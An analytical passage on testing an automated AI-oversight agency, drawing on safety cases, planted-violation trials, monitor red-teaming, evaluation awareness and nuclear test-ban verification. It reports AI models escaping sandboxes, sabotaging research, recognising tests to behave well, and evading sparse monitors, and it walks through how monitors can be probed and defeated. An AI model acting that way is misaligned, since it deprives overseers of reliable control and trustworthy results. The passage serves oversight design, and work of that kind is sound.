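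Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can miss a fault, and an opponent may search better than they did. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

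The bridges support the case for theory more than for proof. As Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody treats those estimates as guarantees. His main example is the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the software would have left about 80% of the risk.

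Dickson doubts that anyone will soon model the most serious AI threats precisely enough for a proof. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a human body for years. A commenter calls this test unfair because supporters of provable safety also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee is easier because, like the hub's proof, it concerns what the machine will accept, but it protects people only from those pathogens.

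Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model and verifier only shift the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious system if they differ. The guarantee can also cover only a short period and lapse unless someone verifies the system again.

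Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, the guarantee over 60 days is about 94%. If ε is 1%, it falls to about 55%. The proof is equally good in both cases, and the difference comes only from how far people can trust the model of the world. Finding a reliable value for ε requires evidence from outside the proof.

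Allowing for uncertainty can also make a guarantee too weak to be useful. A world model for the 60-day rule would have to allow for everything the developer's staff might do, including passing on the new model's ideas as their own. The agency could then prove that the new model had no influence on its successor only if nobody at the company could read what the new model wrote. It could still prove that the hub never lets the new model edit the successor's code.

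Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to make reliable plans. They may be right, but the AI's understanding of the world could exist only in its weights, where no auditor could check it. They also accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and easy to understand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable world models as a "vision". Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

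Guaranteeing only some modules of a system is more modest and can be done sooner. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such partial guarantees reduce how much people have to control directly. For the agency, those modules would be the clock, the signature checks and the limits on exempt jobs.

### When nobody can rehearse the first real use

For the auditor and the officials, the agency has to rely on tests and experience. One argument holds that these can't be enough in the case that matters most:

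1. The first AI that the system really has to restrain will be more capable than any AI used in its tests.
2. That AI may behave differently from the ones in the tests.
3. If the system fails, the damage may be irreversible, so nobody can fix the fault and try again.
4. Therefore nobody can know before the first real use that the system will work.

Testers who have only older models will always be behind, because a new frontier model is usually more capable than those models. But the 60-day rule leaves time to test the system with the new model itself. From the first day, testers could put the model in a closed environment and instruct it to get a forbidden job past a copy of the hub. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape their isolated environments and reach the internet. In August, OpenAI also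 held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Such trials narrow the gap in capability but can't close it, because thousands of copies working for weeks may manage what a few copies in a short test could not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier evaluations hadn't captured. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that test results carry over only if the test resembles real use. A model that recognises a test may also behave well until it is over. This is a serious problem when testing whether a model would break the rule unprompted, but a smaller one when testing whether it can forge a signature, because testers can order it to try, although it might not try its hardest.

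The failures OpenAI has described were recoverable. The company paused access to the long-running model, used the failures to design new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In both cases, people could still stop the model. A breach of the 60-day rule might also be reversible if the agency found it quickly, because the developer could discard the altered training filter and repeat the affected part of the run. That would not be enough if the successor had already trained another model, or if a model had copied itself to unmonitored computers.

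The argument therefore rules out certainty, but testing is still useful. All three premises are matters of degree, and the agency can weaken them by testing with the newest model and by finding breaches early. Smaller steps between models would also help, because each model would be more like the last. The argument applies equally to human inspectors, who have never had to restrain such an AI either, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to software.

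### A safety case for the agency

Engineers in other industries also have to approve systems whose worst failures they can't reproduce in tests. They often organize their evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A typical safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. Reviewers can then challenge a particular claim instead of having to accept or reject a set of test results as a whole.

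OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The documentation would cover the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), its containment and its monitoring. Developers would store records of agents' activity where nobody could alter them.

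Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the head of safety, would all work for OpenAI. Training would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

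The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover how a developer uses a model after training. The 60-day rule is about that stage. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, so if a safety case relied on them, an outside reviewer would have to take that part on trust.

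Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors working with OpenAI, plans to examine four smaller claims that can support each other. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes them: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If a model can hide its reasoning, the last claim fails, and finding no attempts becomes weaker evidence that there were none.

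The 60-day agency could write a safety case for its own system. Its main claim might be that the agency will stop at least three in four violations within two weeks. That requires four steps to succeed in order. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The violation appears in records that reach the agency | Inspections, and comparison of logs with compute | 90% |
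| The auditor flags it | Planted-violation tests | 95% |
| An official confirms it within a week | Past decisions, and second opinions from colleagues | 90% |
| The work stops | Timed stop commands, and the proof of the hub's code | 99% |

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 76%

By the same calculation, making the last step certain to work would raise the total only to 77%, while getting 99% of violations into the records would raise it to 84%. The agency could easily put too much effort into proving the hub's code correct, because that can be done mathematically, even though incomplete logs are a much larger source of failure.

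These percentages describe ordinary violations. A developer trying to evade the rule would choose work that left no record, and for that kind of work the figure might be close to zero instead of 90%. The safety case would therefore need a separate argument about deliberate evasion, supported by surprise inspections, whistleblowers and trials in which experts try to defeat the system. It should also show that the agency won't stop too much lawful research and that a government couldn't easily use the system against a company it disliked.

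People outside the agency should review the case, since its own managers would want the system approved. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff explain how a plan might fail, and the agency could require them too. The case should also state what would invalidate it, such as a new auditor or a frontier model whose reasoning is much harder to read. After such a change, the agency's software would lose the power to grant or halt anything until the agency had repeated the affected tests. During that time, a new frontier model could do research only if an official approved each job.

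## Testing an oversight system before relying on it

The 60-day agency's safety case used invented percentages for the steps between a violation and a halt. The agency could replace them with measurements by running six kinds of test, starting with those that disturb developers least. It should set each pass mark before it sees any results, or it may settle for whatever score the system gets. The pass marks below are examples.

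| Test | What goes in | What the agency measures | Pass mark | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Valid, expired and forged permits, wrong dates, broken connections | Whether each part responds correctly | No errors | How the parts and people work together |
| Planted violations | Staged breaches on the developer's own systems | Share that the auditors flag | No misses in 300 | Kinds of breach nobody thought of |
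| Blind trial | Staged breaches and innocent look-alikes, unknown to staff | Share that officials decide correctly, and how fast | 90% of breaches confirmed within a week, and few look-alikes | Pressure from a powerful company |
| Shadow operation | All real jobs for several months | False alarms and workload | At most one false alarm per 5,000 permitted jobs | Conduct once findings have consequences |
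| Full exercise | A staged breach, followed by a real stop | Time from breach to stop, and harm to lawful work | 11 stops out of 11 within two weeks | A developer that resists |
| Staged authority | Real cases, with limited powers | Wrongful orders and late discoveries | Set separately for each power | Emergencies worse than any so far |

### Parts, planted violations and blind trials

Component tests take little effort, and the agency can repeat them whenever its software changes. It should also run them on the live system, because someone may have switched off a part that passed its test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a setting meant only for internal use stopped the filter from blocking harmful biological content and from recording what it flagged. The agency could guard against this by sending a marked,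 forbidden request along every live route each hour and checking that the hub refuses it and logs the refusal.

In a planted-violation test, the agency's testers might have the new model rewrite a training filter on day 12, under a research plan that covers only refusal tests. The model would change a decoy copy of the successor's code, because changing the real code would break the rule. Embedded evaluators could run the job on the developer's computers, so that it passes through the real logs. Handing the auditor a finished record would not test whether violations reach the records, which was one of the weakest steps in the safety case.

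In a blind trial, the testers also hide which cases are staged from officials and most of the developer's staff. They could first give a court a hash of the list, so that nobody can add or drop cases unnoticed afterwards. The trial includes innocent look-alikes because an official who confirmed every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for developers, called oversight red-teaming. A company builds an isolated copy of its research environment and instructs or trains a model to subvert the work there, for example by sabotaging experiments or manipulating test results. The company logs every attempt and detection, and reports the percentage of attempts detected, overall and for each type of task. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because the copy has to resemble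 the company's real systems.

Bodkin and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity, which is how well an organisation could supervise its research, from the oversight it actually achieves. Red-teaming measures only capacity. A company might catch 95% of staged sabotage and still leave the monitor off on a busy cluster. Red-teaming also doesn't measure how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Bodkin and colleagues add that it tests the automated systems more than the people who are supposed to understand the work. The agency's blind trials would cover part of that gap, because officials have to decide the cases. Testers should also pose as dishonest employees, since the 60-day rule applies to the developer as well as its model.

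Outside red-teaming of this kind has begun. According to METR's *Updates*, testers spent three weeks on internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and later three weeks on those at OpenAI, finding several new vulnerabilities each time. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) describes a pilot against the Anthropic feature that decides whether to allow a coding agent's next action. The pilot was meant to develop the method. These exercises help companies find weaknesses to fix, but a list of weaknesses doesn't give an agency the detection rate it would need to set a pass mark.

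A detection rate can also mislead if the monitor sees only part of the activity. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August all happened where the company sampled only 0.2% of activity. At that sampling rate, a monitor that recognises 99% of the violations it reads would catch about 0.2% of violations confined to a single record. Even if a violation left evidence in 100 separate records, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including at least one. The agency should therefore multiply every detection rate by the share of the work that its auditors read.

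### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose that the auditors miss a fraction p of violations, and that the trials are independent. The chance that they catch all n planted violations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no misses in 300 trials, the agency can therefore claim a miss rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.01%, it needs 30,000 trials with no misses. At the earlier rate of 20 violations a month, a 1% miss rate would let one through about every five months, and a 0.01% rate about one every 40 years. If a tester needs an hour to stage each breach, staging 30,000 would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

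A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, which is 1.6% for 300 trials. The agency would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to support a 1% bound. Even a good system can miss a violation during the test. The pair of auditors with independent errors in the earlier example missed 0.25% of violations, so it would complete 300 trials without a miss only 47% of the time.

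The formula assumes that each trial is new. Testers will be tempted to write 30 scenarios and have software make ten variants of each, because that is much cheaper than inventing 300. But an auditor that misses one variant will probably miss others like it. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials carry about as much information as:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent trials

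The bound then rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If all ten variants always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 30 trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

The bound also covers only violations like the planted ones. Suppose that one real violation in ten is of a kind the testers never imagined, and that the auditors miss half of those. Even if they miss only 1% of the familiar kinds, the total miss rate is:

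0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

More trials of the familiar kinds wouldn't reveal this.

If a developer discovers one kind of violation that the auditors usually miss, it can commit only that kind, and the average detection rate across all kinds no longer matters. It might discover this by trial and error on a private copy of the oversight system. If the system misses 1% of attempts, a developer that makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use against the real system. The agency should therefore have some testers search for the worst case, and report their results separately from the average.

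The agency could also fool itself by testing until it gets the answer it wants. A system that misses exactly 1% of violations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a miss. If engineers retest it after each of ten small changes that don't help, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The agency should count every attempt and use new violations for each.

### Shadow operation and looking back

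Planted violations show how often the auditors miss something, but reveal little about false alarms. Shadow operation measures false alarms, because almost all real jobs are lawful. If the system wrongly flags none of 15,000 permitted jobs, the same formula gives an upper bound of one in 5,000 on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, half of a single auditor's flags were real at that rate. Developers there ran 100,000 jobs a month, so the agency would have enough jobs within a week. The trial should run for longer to include unusual periods, such as the first days after a new model finishes training. Officials must investigate the flags as if the system were already in use, or nobody will know which were false.

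OpenAI's internal monitor comes close to shadow operation, because it reviews agents' work after they finish instead of blocking it. In five months it covered tens of millions of coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staged tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

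Comparing the monitor's findings with employees' reports is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the monitor's own opinion. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. Ten reports with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%. Employees also report only what they notice, and those violations are probably the easiest for a monitor to find too. If both missed a well-hidden violation, their findings would still match perfectly.

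Developers could rehearse their side of the system as well. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger from the company's deployed models as practice for duties that might apply later. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, and the company published an internal review and one by METR alongside the report. Under the 60-day rule, developers could spend a few months filing research plans and registering models before mistakes have consequences. Shadow operation can't show how developers would behave afterwards, since nobody has a reason to evade findings that have no effect.

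Some mistakes are found only later. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from training runs. For each item, the company records what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects it had, and when they were found. It then reports the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, grouped by severity. If defects rise while the level of review stays the same, the work probably needs more supervision.

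The 60-day agency could do this after each successor's release. It would choose some changes to the successor's training code at random, trace which model made them, and give investigators weeks instead of minutes for each. It could also re-examine old records with a newer auditor. Anthropic did something similar after discovering the disabled filters, by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period. The Next Web reports that the search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed, so the agency should require developers to keep records long after the 60 days end.

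Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take more effort than the other oversight measures they propose for companies. People and AI often write code together, so companies would need to track who wrote which part, and researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. The results can also mislead if reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes, because reviewed work may then contain more defects than unreviewed work even though the review helps. Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives measure problems after they have happened, and that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation should stop. A regulator could set one, for example that the auditor might lose its power to clear jobs if a retrospective found more than two undetected violations in a year.

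Chan and colleagues also propose that companies log real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, including the method of detection and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had only misunderstood. They suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A rising total could mean that models are behaving worse or that monitors are improving. Planted violations can help distinguish between these explanations, because testers know how many they staged.

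### A real stop, then authority in stages

In the full exercise, the agency stages a violation without warning the officials and lets the case run until the developer's research account closes. It then checks that no work continued on another cluster and that lawful jobs restarted without damage. The claim in the safety case was that the agency would stop at least three in four violations within two weeks. A system that stopped exactly three in four would succeed in 11 exercises in a row only 4% of the time (0.75^11), so 11 successes would support the claim.

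The system in the safety case would probably fail this exercise. It had a 76% chance of stopping a violation, so its chance of stopping all 11 is about 5%. To demonstrate the performance it claims, the agency would have to build a system that performs much better. Even a system that stopped 95% of violations would pass only 57% of the time. The agency could run a longer series and allow a few failures, but each exercise interrupts real research, so it will never be able to run thousands of them. The evidence about people will therefore remain weaker than the evidence about software.

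Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company, on its own initiative, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor. It designed the monitor so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it. Most of the training then restarted, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the monitor was ready. The pause shows that a developer can stop part of its training and restart it in stages, but not that it would obey an outsider's order to stop at a more difficult time.

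A worrying test result also doesn't make a developer stop by itself. In a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says that the researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway. In an exercise, by contrast, the developer has agreed beforehand to comply and won't send lawyers to contest a staged finding.

If the system passes, a legislature could still give the software its powers one at a time:

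1. The software recommends, and officials make every decision.
2. It can order a developer to preserve logs.
3. It can freeze the new model's research account for up to a day while an official looks at the case.
4. It can impose a longer hold that takes effect unless an official cancels it.

Only an official could restart the 60 days at any stage. Each stage should require more evidence than the last because mistakes would do more harm. With two independent auditors and five developers, the earlier example produced ten false flags a month. An order to preserve logs after each false flag would disrupt developers little, but if each led to a one-day freeze, every developer would lose an average of two days of research a month. The agency might therefore require fewer false flags before the third stage. It should also be able to take a power back quickly, for instance after a wrongful freeze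 that officials can't explain.

At 20 real violations a month, the agency would need 15 months to see 300. Developers would have released several new models by then, and a good record with the old models may not apply to the new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is one reason a system that passes a test may behave differently in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model closed questions, such as whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Models respond differently to the same wording, so the researchers selected up to five questions for each model that best revealed its ability.

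The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Some of the increase among Anthropic's models may reflect size, since Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one.

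In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues built on, the best of nine models scored 0.83, and up to 0.95 on records of agents at work. The two studies used different records and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress. Li and colleagues also found that the style of the model that wrote a record affected the scores. In an experiment with six models, style accounted for about 11% of the variation, so some apparent awareness may be a reaction to style.

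A second kind of evidence comes from what models write unprompted. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in its reasoning in up to a third of runs designed to test for scheming. Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Rodriguez says Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time.

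Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Studies cited by Li and colleagues found that suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested changed models' behaviour on safety tests. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did so visibly.

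The agency can allow for this when it tests whether the new model would break the rule unprompted. Suppose that the model recognises a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials carry information, so after n trials without a violation, the bound becomes:

3 ÷ (n × (1 − a))

If the model recognises half of 300 trials as tests, the agency can claim only that the violation rate is below 2%, instead of below 1%. If it recognises 90%, the bound is 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about unobserved behaviour. The agency's AI auditor might also recognise staged violations and examine them more carefully than real ones.

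### When the supervised model outgrows its supervisor

The agency will sometimes have to supervise a new model with an older auditor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap grows by having models play four games. One side, the guard, tried to detect or prevent something that the other side was trying to get away with. They rated each model separately in both roles using Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win:

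Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) ÷ 400))

The guard wins half the time if the two scores are equal, and about 9% of the time if the opponent is 400 points ahead. They then compared these scores with a general Elo rating, which is based on people's preferences between models' answers, to see how much general ability helped in each role.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
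|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is the highest, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four percentages are calculated, not measured directly at that gap. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and calculated the best outcome from closing the gap in steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, and the calculation assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated.

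In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped guards but hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster than guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. The agency should therefore give its auditor tasks in which extra ability helps the checker more than the party being checked, and should measure whether it does instead of assuming so.

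Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple and that they told models to deceive instead of training them to. Planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. They used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind today's, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current auditor could do. The finding that success depends heavily on the task is more likely to hold for newer models.

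They also consider repeated risk. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly with each new model, the chance that it has never failed falls to 50% after 69 models. Five developers that each produced four models a year would reach that number in about three and a half years. A miss rate that looks small in one certification can therefore be too high for a permanent system.

Other experiments had more hopeful results, but under stricter conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes weaker overseers whose combined objections restrain a stronger agent. The system adjusts its caution based on the violations observed so far. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 9.7% in a programming test in which the agent was instructed to insert vulnerabilities, and 10.9% in a second, very different environment. The guarantee assumes that the system learns after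 each step whether a violation occurred. It tolerates limited errors and delays, but the 60-day agency might learn of a violation only months later, or never.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment closer to what the agency needs. Agents attempted an extra task alongside an ordinary one, while another model tried to detect the extra task. METR varied the strength of both the agents and the monitoring model and measured the effect on detection. The agency could repeat such an experiment with each new model to measure how quickly detection falls as its auditor gets older. The results would give it some basis for deciding when to replace the auditor, though a trend over three past generations may not continue into a fourth. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier developer using this kind of layered oversight in production.

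### Keeping a pass valid

Several remedies aim to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. In one, testers can take a real conversation, remove the last replies and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this and found that traces of the original model's style still affected the results, even when they replaced nine messages. They recommend using real records from the same family of models. The 60-day rule makes this easier because the new model can serve customers during the wait and would soon produce real records of its own.

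The agency could also apply their method to its planted violations. If a capable model can't distinguish the staged records from real ones much better than chance, they are probably realistic enough. If it can, testers know which scenarios to rewrite. Passing this check doesn't guarantee realism, since a newer model might notice clues that the older one missed.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't let people anticipate new problems. Random samples would also miss most rare violations, but the agency could use them to check whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary work as in tests.

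Certification can be repeated to account for change over time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. It expected this second finding to change substantially within months. METR designed the assessment to be repeated and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

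Repeating a test shows whether earlier results still hold, but there is little evidence yet on how much it reduces violations. It also works only if companies can't avoid an unwelcome result. Participants in METR's pilot could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and could redact or anonymise it. METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't central to its assessment. A law establishing the 60-day agency could make each new test compulsory, set when the old certificate expires, and require the agency to publish failures as well as passes.

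## What earlier monitoring and automatic-stop systems show

No government has yet run an automated system like the 60-day agency's, but several have run similar systems for other purposes. Scientists spent years rehearsing a network that detects nuclear explosions, stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices collapse, and American power plants owe penalties that software can calculate from a sensor's readings. Each case has a record of what people tested beforehand and what still went wrong.

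### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. In the early 1960s seismologists could detect many tremors that they could not identify as one or the other, so a ban on all nuclear tests would have required inspectors to visit some of the sites. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to seven, while the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

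Part of the dispute was technical. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, estimated the largest explosion the Soviet Union could set off without a reasonable prospect of detection. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* gives his figures as 1 kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) in granite, 2 in limestone, and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. Better instruments or more test explosions could confirm or correct such figures.

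They couldn't settle the number of inspections. Suppose the instruments leave 50 events a year unexplained, ten of these are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have about a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have about an 81% chance. If only one of the 50 events is a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. Better seismology could reduce the number of unexplained events, but couldn't show whether an 81% risk of exposure would deter a government, or whether the extra assurance was worth four more visits by foreigners to sensitive sites.

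American negotiators had tried to present the number of inspections as a scientific matter. A document from the Eisenhower years, in ICAAD's online archive, rejects a quota based on a "purely political decision" and insists that the number rest on scientific facts and detection capabilities. But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed. War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

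The 60-day agency could have the same argument with developers. Its planted-violation tests might support a miss rate below 1%, but the legislature would have to decide whether 1% is low enough. If it doesn't set a limit before the tests, people who dislike the system can keep asking for more evidence, and it will be hard to tell technical objections from political ones.

### Rehearsing the seismic network

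Scientists from more than 50 countries worked on how to verify a nuclear test ban from 1976 to 1996, in a group set up by the UN's disarmament conference. They ran three trials, which North and Stead describe in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. In 1984 the countries exchanged basic readings by telex. In the second trial, in the early 1990s, they also exchanged recordings of ground movement, and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington processed them for six weeks. Reconciling the four centres' results was so complicated that the group decided to use only one centre. Testing each centre separately would not have revealed this problem.

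The third trial ran at full scale from January 1995 to February 2000, starting well over a year before states began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. A prototype centre published a reviewed list of events for every day except one week in May 1995, when its database failed. The lists contained 99,212 events in total.

Software detected the signals and proposed events, and analysts corrected the results. They rejected about half of the proposed events and added about a tenth of the events on the final list themselves. The centre had chosen settings that produced this many rejections, so it had planned for the time analysts would spend on them. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their lists differed mainly on events near the limit of what the system could detect. The 60-day agency could similarly use the second opinions it collects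 on its officials' decisions to find which kinds of case are borderline.

After the trial's first year, *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) reported that the network performed as theory predicted in regions with enough stations. Coverage was uneven, so confidence about other regions rested on the same theory. The scientists still had to improve reliability, computer security, and methods for proving that data were authentic. Ringdal credited much of the trial's success to evaluators who understood the system but didn't operate it, and whose procedures the group had planned before building anything.

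### The record against North Korea

An automated station in Kazakhstan recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests from more than 3,000 miles away (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2017). The CTBTO, the monitoring organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty, describes its response to the fourth in *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. The explosion took place at 01:30 UTC on 6 January 2016, and by 01:36 the software had detected it from the signals of 27 stations. Later analysis confirmed that it was man-made. After the 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia also picked up radioactive xenon. CTBTO scientists took this as confirmation of a nuclear explosion, and it was valuable because it didn't depend on interpreting seismic signals.

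These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and used a known site. A government that wanted to hide a test could make it very small, explode the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shaking, or disguise it among mining blasts. The National Research Council judged in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that no other methods of evasion deserved serious discussion. The National Academies estimated that a government testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with a cavity, to keep the risk of detection to 10% or less. Politicians can use that estimate to judge the risk of relying on the network.

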